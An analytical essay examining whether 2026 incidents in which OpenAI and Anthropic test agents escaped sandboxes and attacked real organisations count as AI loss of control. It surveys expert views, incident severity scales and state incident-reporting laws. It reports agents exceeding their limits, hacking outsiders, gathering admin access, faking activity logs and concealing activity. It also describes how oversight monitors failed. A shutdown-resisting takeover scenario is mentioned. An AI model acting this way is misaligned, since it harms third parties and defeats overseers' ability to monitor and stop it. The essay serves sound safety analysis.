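A good outcome supports this view only if it came from a safeguard that the operator built to stop such incidents. Hugging Face's security team cut off network access to stop an intruder, whereas the crash of OpenAI's package server on 4 July interrupted the agents by accident. The long-horizon episode meets this condition fairly well, because OpenAI had kept access limited and monitored so that it could withdraw the model if something went wrong, and then did so.

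The layer must also act in time, and how fast that is depends on the harm. CyberScoop concludes that detection at Hugging Face came "too late to stop the loss", because agents had already reached private data and stolen keys. In the NanoGPT case, OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post's spread did no harm because it contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained a password, closing it would not have helped once someone had copied it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports an incident in September in which speed was still a problem, even after the summer's reforms.

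It is harder to establish whether luck played a part. One way to check is to ask whether the outcome would have been the same if an accidental detail had been different. In one test, the monitor missed the long-horizon model's command, and only a time-out stopped it from going through. Mowshowitz also considers it lucky that models have largely left their sandboxes to report finished work, because that is how people found out. A model that left for another reason might not have announced it.

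Monitors also depend on luck in more ordinary ways. Roon notes that the software behind them sometimes goes down, and that people who read too many false alarms stop looking. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, replied that planning can reduce such failures, so monitoring can be a critical part of safety even though it isn't a cure-all. Roon agreed. The long-horizon monitor, for example, sends its alarm to the user whose work it has just interrupted, who has an obvious reason to let the model carry on. Planning could fix this weakness. Under the August rules, the most serious alarms in training and testing go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams instead.

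## The view that control was lost before anyone stopped the system

A driver who falls asleep on a straight road may wake before the car hits anything. Few people would say he was in control while he slept, even though the brakes and steering worked the whole time. If a rumble strip at the edge of the road woke him, the strip worked, but he was still asleep when he reached it.

Some observers take this view of the July incident. They define control as the ability to direct and stop a system while it is acting. An operator that doesn't know what its system is doing can't do either, so in their view it has lost control until it finds out, whatever happens later. They can accept that layered safeguards limited the harm, because their claim is about the days before the safeguards took effect.

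### Who says that control was lost

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told a summit in India on 14 November 2026 that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening", according to Hindustan Times. As an example, he said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face and then came back. He added that such events had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets.

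It is hard to check how much of OpenAI's infrastructure the agents controlled. OpenAI says that its models compromised "parts of" its internal research infrastructure. Lovely (2026) writes in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that agents took control of an entire cluster of research servers after the Hugging Face attack, but that outsiders don't know what this means in practice because OpenAI won't tell them. Russell also moves quickly from saying that agents gained control to saying that OpenAI lost it. In computer security, controlling a machine means being able to give it any command, and an intruder and the owner can both have that ability at the same time. OpenAI's responders were still able to remove the agents' administrator accounts on 20 July.

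Transformer, a publication about AI, had reached a similar verdict in July, soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It called the incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", meaning that an AI had acted autonomously in ways its developers or operators did not intend. This test is very broad because it doesn't depend on what the operator knew. It arguably covers an episode that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. Hindustan Times reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The agent had certainly misbehaved, but it is difficult to say what control OpenAI had lost, so Transformer's test works better as a definition of misalignment.

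Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, more surprisingly holds this view too, though his exact words are uncertain. Envisioning's *Loss of Control* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, quotes him as calling the incident "a real loss of control incident" in an interview with Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder* says he made the remarks on Y Combinator's podcast on Monday (27 July). Its summary quotes "real reminder" and "loss of control incidents" as separate phrases, so Envisioning may have merged them.

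The interview appears to be the one Altman gave at Startup School, a Y Combinator event. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, whose writer watched that interview, quotes him as saying that anyone who isn't "at least a little bit scared or humbled" isn't taking the matter seriously enough. IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, includes a translation of the same remark and also reports him saying that loss-of-control accidents are not entirely theoretical. That closely matches another sentence in Envisioning's entry. Altman therefore put the incident in this category, even if the famous phrase is not his exact wording.

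We give Altman's admission that his company had lost control less weight than we normally would give such an admission from a chief executive, because he was using the incident to argue that no single company, person or model should hold too much power, and that more people should have access to AI so that they can build defences. He was also in Washington that week to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). By September he was more guarded, and told Axios (2026) that people could not "project all sorts of things" onto the Hugging Face incident.

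None of the three statements says that OpenAI lost control because it didn't know what its agents were doing. Mowshowitz came closer in July, describing "a total lack of oversight" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* on thezvi. He wrote that the model had not worked hard to cover its tracks and that "OpenAI just didn't look". His claim about the model's tracks now needs some qualification, because The Indian Express reports that outside investigators later found that some agents had explored ways to conceal parts of their activity. But he seems to have been right about the main cause, since OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations.

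In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues more generally that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

### Which step carries the conclusion

The argument has four steps:

1. The system acts outside its permitted scope.
2. The operator does not know.
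3. While this lasts, the operator has no working means of interrupting the system.
4. The operator regains control afterwards.

The first step establishes only a breach. Someone who watches an agent leave its sandbox and can shut it off immediately has a containment problem but still decides what happens next.

The fourth step is a response to people who infer from a recovery that control was never lost. It is not evidence that the operator lost control. Aviation is a useful precedent because a crew can lose control of an aircraft, recover it and land safely. SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2025), part of a reference site on air safety, lists in-flight loss of control as a cause of both accidents and serious incidents, which are events that nearly became accidents. AI definitions that require the loss to be almost irreversible, such as the one in the International AI Safety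 Report, are stricter.

The third step, if true, would be enough by itself, because an agent that keeps going after every order to stop is out of control even if the whole company is watching. But OpenAI had working means of interruption, and its responders used them in early July and again from 19 July. The third step holds only if a means of interruption doesn't count as working when nobody knows they need to use it, and in that case the step repeats the second one.

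The conclusion therefore depends on the operator's ignorance. Engineering research offers some support for giving ignorance this much weight. *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases*, by Holloway and Johnson, examines five accidents involving commercial aircraft and concludes that a safety case for an advanced flight control system needs evidence that the system will receive accurate and timely information. A safety case is a structured argument, made in advance and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The paper is about automatic controls rather than human supervisors, but the reasoning carries over, because a controller with the wrong picture of events can correct them only by luck.

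### When OpenAI did not know

The second step is true of only part of the summer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs, and failing to act on a sign is different from missing it. In June, for example, on-call staff saw a warning sign and made a bad decision to let the ExploitGym run continue.

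The May warning is harder to classify because it never reached the leaders who later needed it. What the team knew in May counts when we grade OpenAI's detection, but for anyone to be in control, the information has to reach someone who understands what it means and can act on it.

The view is strongest for the period from 8 to 19 July, when, by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company had recognised the new breach. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place in that period. The view therefore fits the most serious part of the incident well, but fits the preceding six weeks only partly.

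OpenAI may also have had some choice about how much it knew. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is right, OpenAI deserves more blame for its ignorance, but it still had no more control in July.

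### Whether every software fault would count

One objection is that the argument applies too broadly. Suppose a payroll program underpays some pensioners by a penny a month, which its operator never permitted, and nobody notices for ten years. By the argument above, the operator lost control of its payroll for a decade, which sounds absurd.

People who hold this view can accept that some ordinary software faults count as losses of control. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. It seems natural to say that Knight lost control of its trading system, although no AI agent was involved.

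More could go wrong in Knight's case than in the payroll case while nobody understood the problem. Even more can go wrong with an agent, because it uses what it finds to choose its next step rather than just repeating one fault. In July, OpenAI's agents went from reaching a public website to running commands inside Hugging Face within days. Even with a perfect description of what the agents had done on the first day, OpenAI could not have known where they would be on the last.

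The argument therefore needs the added condition that ignorance amounts to a loss of control only when the system can take new and seriously harmful steps in the meantime. This condition excludes the payroll program but still covers the July incident. It also restores a useful part of Transformer's test, the emphasis on the AI having acted autonomously.

Even with this condition, the term could cover many events. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Hindustan Times describes these as loss-of-control incidents. Many of them might not meet the condition, but a term that people apply eleven times a day is not very useful for warning of serious events. People who use it in this sense should say what the operator lost control of and for how long.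 It is much easier to dispute "OpenAI lost control of its ExploitGym agents for 11 days" with evidence than "OpenAI lost control".

### Being able to stop and knowing to stop

The other objection is that OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any moment if it had looked. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of it in an essay that The Indian Express describes. They concede that they expected AI companies to apply basic controls better than they have. But they don't accept that humans are losing control of AI, partly because humans could intervene in these incidents and partly because the agents were still pursuing tasks people had given them.

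The reply is that the power to stop a system protects no one if it isn't used. OpenAI's off switch did not help Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named itself as the source only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no way to switch the agents off, and OpenAI did not know that it should. Useful control requires the people who can stop a system to also know when they need to.

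This answers the objection as far as protection goes, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the two kinds of failure differ in how they end. One telephone call can end ignorance but not a lack of power. Russell described an extreme case of the latter at the same summit, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, in which an AI system takes over the internet to prevent people from switching it off. Everyone would know about it, but shutting down the internet to stop the system would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

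The July incident differed from the ransom scenario in one important respect, because OpenAI could still stop its agents without intolerable consequences. Russell uses similar language for both kinds of case, so listeners could easily mistake the incident for a small version of the scenario. In September he had told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that it was hard even to describe what a loss of human control might look like, because people may not understand the risk that superintelligence poses.

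The Indian Express suggests that a stronger claim of loss of control would need more evidence that agents pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through controls. The July incident provides some evidence of repeated breaches, since agents got out again after OpenAI's repair, but much less evidence that they pursued their own goals or resisted being stopped.

An operator's ability to stop a system can also weaken without the operator noticing. Before the alert of 19 July, the agents were collecting administrator access, which could have made them harder to stop. OpenAI may well have been able to stop the runs on any day in that period, but it had no way of noticing if that ability was becoming less reliable.

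## The view that these were security failures, not losses of control

Many security specialists say the incidents of 2026 have a simpler explanation than loss of control. Developers told AI systems to attack things, switched off the protections that would normally have stopped them, and put them in environments with a way out, and the systems then attacked. On this view, OpenAI's ignorance in July was an ordinary monitoring fault, and calling the incidents losses of control makes a badly run test sound like a machine escaping human authority.

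### A badly built test

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Klonick, a law professor, points out that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack focused on how capable and persistent its models were. In her view, the evidence showed that the company had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment. She thinks the dramatic version also helps advertise the models.

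She cites two security specialists who commented soon after OpenAI's disclosure. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits told TechCrunch that the episode was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research also saw a massive failure of control, and said that what one person calls a model escaping its sandbox, another would call an admission that the sandbox was built wrong. In an email to Forbes, he asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if a control failure was the cause, as he strongly suspected. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, largely supported both assessments.

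Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents had never needed access to the package server, because people or separate software could have put the packages in a read-only location for them. He said high-security tests are commonly run behind a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The Stack also reports that on 1 July an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on how the company separates each sandbox from the machine it runs on. By OpenAI's account, the agents left through a server that the company had deliberately connected to them, so that separation was not the weak point.

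Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could do this kind of thing in most networks, given suitable software around it. That probably understates what happened, because the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the server and then found others after OpenAI repaired it.

Whether the incident was a security failure or a loss of control matters for how governments respond. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to build a way to shut down their systems. Klonick argues that this addresses the problem of an over-powerful machine, while the incident calls for more ordinary measures, such as independent audits of testing and liability for harm to outsiders. The bill would also require developers to report safety incidents, which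 she recommends too.

Klonick concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", which isn't quite what happened at OpenAI. A boundary can be defeated, meaning that it existed and the system got past it, or missing, meaning that the operator believed in it but had never put it in place. OpenAI says it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments where the trouble began, and that the agents found ways past these restrictions, so the boundary was weak but not missing. Klonick's metaphor is a much better description of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed the day after her article appeared.

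### Tests that were open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its hacking-test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed.

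Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. The models could actually reach the internet, and Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

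| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to an outsider's system, further credentials and one person's details | It used up its budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and several hundred rows of live data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the target stopped responding |
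| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems, which ran a malicious software package it had published, and then a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | One outside company's system, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this at the time. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package removed it automatically within an hour, but that did not end the model's run or alert its operators. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had detected the activity. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

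That incident also gives the engineering explanation some of its best support. The model accidentally cut itself off from the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task with the command meant for that, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. It tried seven more times. Although the model broke into somebody else's system during the run, it is hard to say that it escaped its operator's authority when it kept trying to stop.

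The same gap affected other developers' models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the firm and failed to notice that it matched a little-known real domain. In a handful of runs, models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the real domain. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) cites a CNN report of 5 August on Meta's case, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests.

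Irregular gave the models the target's name and internal addresses. The company doesn't say what each customer's model did, who first noticed Meta's case or how that run ended. It says only that, between them, the models took credentials and got into a live database, and that one went to another site with a similar name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints from security experts that the account left key questions unanswered. The account did not give the total number of incidents.

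### Evidence against the models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a much longer assessment on 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

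The Mythos 5 run is the main reason for the change. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It did not seriously reconsider, and spent most of the session trying to get the package published. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which would be an unusual requirement for an exercise.

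Anthropic tested whether the model had made an honest mistake. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run by itself, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence.

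An unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from publishing by the original route. The model's belief about its environment therefore made some difference, but only once there was no doubt. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incident to an environment that misled the model, but that description fits the start of the run much better than the rest.

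Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers replayed the run and asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had. A notice on the target's system forbidding access reduced how often the model kept interacting with the real system from about 69% to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. A sentence about scope in the original prompt might well have prevented this incident, which supports the engineering explanation.

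But the environment can't explain why some models behave much worse than others in the same situation. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The gap between the models is more informative than the absolute rates, which are probably too high because the software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and because models that called the environment fake were right this time.

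Anthropic attributes part of that gap to its decision to train Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach a model to accept failure. It left them out because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. This fault was in the model, even if training is also engineering, as Klonick could fairly reply. A perfect sandbox would have hidden the fault without fixing it.

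### Whether a false belief is an excuse

Suppose a foreman tells a worker a building is empty and orders him to knock it down. If somebody is inside, few people would blame the worker for the first blow. But if he then hears a voice, decides it must be a radio and keeps going, the foreman's assurance no longer excuses him, because checking would take a minute and a mistake could kill someone.

Mythos 5 was in much the same position. Its belief was reasonable at first, because its operator had told it that there was no internet and such exercises often contain realistic details. That assurance was no longer enough once the model had worked out what its plan would amount to if the internet were real. In replays, it sometimes estimated a 5% or 10% chance that its target was real and carried on. That is far too high a risk of attacking strangers to accept for an exercise. When researchers asked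 why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

A false belief excuses a model only if it would have behaved well without that belief. Even the internal research model, which did stop, does poorly on this test. In July, Anthropic cited its restraint as a reason for cautious optimism, but when researchers later reran it from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome therefore looks lucky, although the model might have stopped later in the other reruns.

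The mistaken belief that the internet was out of reach partly excuses the model, but it doesn't excuse the operators. The model was relying on a false statement from its operator, while Anthropic and Irregular were in a much better position to check. Anthropic concedes that testing every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The model's recklessness doesn't excuse the operators either, since containment is meant for systems that behave badly.

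### What a missing boundary means for a verdict

An incident can be both a security failure and a loss of control, because the first term describes a cause and the second a condition. The security blog WeLiveSecurity rejects the idea of a rogue agent in July and blames "a human failing to control the AI agents involved", which still implies that the agents were not under control. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as warning signs of loss of control but finds similar causes. Operators were responsible for all three conditions that it says the incidents share: disabled safety filters, no live monitoring and some route to the internet.

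Irregular is right to insist, as Semafor reports, that what happened in its tests was not a "sandbox escape". Mythos 5 did get online using credentials it found during the exercise, and the internal research model went through machines it had been told to attack, but neither had to defeat a barrier meant to keep it offline. The incidents are therefore evidence of what these models do when they find a way out, and of how long operators can fail to notice, but not that the models can break out of a well-built sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's tests differed in that the model had internet access by design, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

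Prevention still failed in Irregular's tests, because the operators had approved an environment without internet access and the models acted outside it. In one respect a missing boundary is worse than a defeated one, because a barrier takes time to get past and can produce failed attempts that somebody might notice. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one attempt in July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but Irregular's open connection gave no such warning.

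A missing boundary is also much easier to find in advance than an unknown flaw in an existing one. The consultancy Forrester advises developers to manage tests like these as offensive operations, with an independent containment check and agreed abort conditions before anything runs. Such a check should have found Irregular's open connection within minutes, but it might have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server.

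## The view that control is lost by degrees

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misusing the package server and could have stopped them. On 8 July, they could still have stopped the agents but did not know that any had got out. By 19 July, the agents held administrator accounts, and another model was using access that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's control weakened from each date to the next, and anyone giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether it lost control has to draw a line somewhere between them. Some researchers therefore prefer to ask how much control an operator lost.

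*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons for grading loss of control. First, it can be "creeping", so that nobody can say when it happened, especially while it is happening. Second, if people use the same words for a deleted database and a global catastrophe, they risk raising false alarms that lead others to ignore later warnings.

But an engineer eventually has to decide whether to stop a run, and a company has to decide whether to report an incident. A scale helps with these yes-or-no decisions only if its cut-offs are in sensible places.

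### Degrees of harm and recovery

Stix and her colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt, which covers both the system's further actions and any harmful process it has already started. This gave them three degrees:

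- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain at little or no cost. The damage stays below about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all four end in human extinction.

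The $1.4 billion figure is Stix and colleagues' inflation-adjusted version of a threshold from a 2011 American government risk assessment. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, but set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore be a national emergency by the original standard but only a deviation by Apollo's.

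Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. They infer from their scenarios that the term doesn't cover anything that had happened by 2025. This inference seems weak to us, because people write scenarios about disasters that need planning for, and even the least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion. The scenarios are evidence of what worries researchers, but not of where control begins to fail. Stix and colleagues do concede that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events.

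A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, severity and persistence, because they found no good way to estimate the cost of persistence separately. Readers therefore can't use the graph to tell an expensive incident that one command would end from an equally expensive one that nobody can stop, which is the difference that matters most when judging control. Stix and colleagues describe the graph as experimental and its boundaries as inexact.

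*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies loss of control first by how easily people could regain it. The paper adopts the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report and splits it into two cases. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan for responding. If it would be impossible, no response can help, and people can only make infrastructure robust enough beforehand to prevent it.

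He then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people have become too dependent on AI or many systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. He also sorts incidents into classes by what it would take to stop them:

- **Class 0** needs only local measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre.
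- **Class 1** needs significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as cutting networks or shutting down whole cloud regions.
- **Class 2** needs an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, with catastrophic side effects.

The mildest accidental condition in Gruetzemacher's scheme is "sub-LOC", in which oversight has weakened but a straightforward path back to full control remains. The boundary between sub-LOC and Class 0 is a little blurred. He writes that even Class 0 incidents can be extremely costly to recover from, but his example is an event that developers can trivially stop without outside help, which sounds more like sub-LOC.

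His most useful idea for the July incident is that stopping a system, which he calls containment, is a separate step from neutralising the threat. If people restore normal operations after containment alone, they face the same threat again. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it restarted its evaluations after the failed repair of early July.

### Warning levels and the missing trigger

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade behaviour instead of cost. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. They define five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

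| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research environments or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployment |
| 3, high | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators that grow more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
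| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate autonomously outside intended parameters while actively undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale; and/or autonomous pursuit of misaligned objectives with cascading effects across interconnected systems or critical infrastructure |

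The July incident could be rated at either end of this table. It started in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but Level 1 requires the indications to stay within the evaluation, and these agents broke into another company's live systems. They also operated outside their intended limits and got round network isolation, which seems to satisfy the second half of Level 4. A rater who reads "and/or" to mean that the second half is enough would call the incident severe, while one who also expects widespread production incidents would not.

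Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the levels to describe the general state of risk, much as Britain's terrorism threat level does, and they took no position on the level in February 2026. Using the levels to grade a single incident goes beyond their intended purpose.

None of these scales defines when the person on call should act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and they link this to a wider disagreement. Developers' published safety frameworks do not share a consistent approach to escalation, and experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

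A trigger for action also has to depend on different facts than a grade does. Nobody knew in June how much the incident would cost or how hard the agents would be to stop, so a scale based on either would have been useless to the on-call staff. They did know that agents had reached machines outside their task. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule depends on that kind of fact, not on the damage so far.

### Rating the barriers instead of the damage

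The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990 by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, can rate an event as serious even if it hurt nobody. It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents.

Raters assess an event on three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers and controls inside the plant, and damage to "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safety provisions. The worst result becomes the grade, so a good result on one criterion can't offset a bad one on another.

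An event without consequences can score only under the third heading. The agency's user manual gives the scoring procedure, which has three steps for most facilities.

1. The rater asks how bad the outcome would have been if every safety layer had failed. This sets a ceiling. It is Level 3 if the outcome could have reached Level 5 or above, Level 2 if it could have reached Level 3 or 4, and Level 1 for anything smaller.
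2. The rater counts the independent layers that were still working. For the most dangerous facilities, one remaining layer or none gives Level 3, two give Level 2, three give Level 1 and more than three give Level 0.
3. The rater may add one level, up to the ceiling, for a common-cause failure, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture.

A variant for reactors running at power also considers how often the triggering event is expected to occur. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, an electrical fault stopped two of a reactor's four emergency generators from starting automatically. The event was rated Level 2 even though the plant released no radiation. A 1989 fire at Vandellòs in Spain disabled several safety systems and was rated Level 3, also without a release.

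This procedure avoids treating a harmless ending as proof that the safeguards were sound. It would be hard to apply to AI, though. Nuclear engineers can estimate what a reactor would release if everything failed, while experts disagree widely about the worst that OpenAI's agents could have done. A capable agent can also search for weak points in its remaining barriers, unlike a reactor, so two intact layers may be less reassuring. Nuclear regulators have a separate method for estimating how close a harmless event came to being an accident.

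### What the law counts

Most of the legal tests lean the other way and start from harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds:

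1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

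The first three kinds require actual harm. The fourth requires deception but not harm, so an agent that openly leaves its sandbox would not meet it. The law does not define loss of control, but this matters little under the third kind, which covers a loss of control only if somebody is hurt.

Earlier versions of the bill may have been broader. A California State Senate press release gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, later amendments added the condition about death or bodily injury.

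At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the July incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about the first three kinds. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a form of conduct the law associates with catastrophic risk, but the harm fell far short of the level required.

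The fourth kind is more doubtful. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, which Mission Local summarises as including agents that faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the logs could well count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. A company could still argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which seems to us the harder condition to meet.

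The public would have learned little from a report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, counted a "critical failure of any technical or organizational controls" as a possible safety incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious breach could have met that test even if it harmed nobody.

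The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that version and adopts the same four kinds of incident as California. Its deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, so the act did not apply in July.

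The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach that leads to none of these is not a serious incident under the Act.

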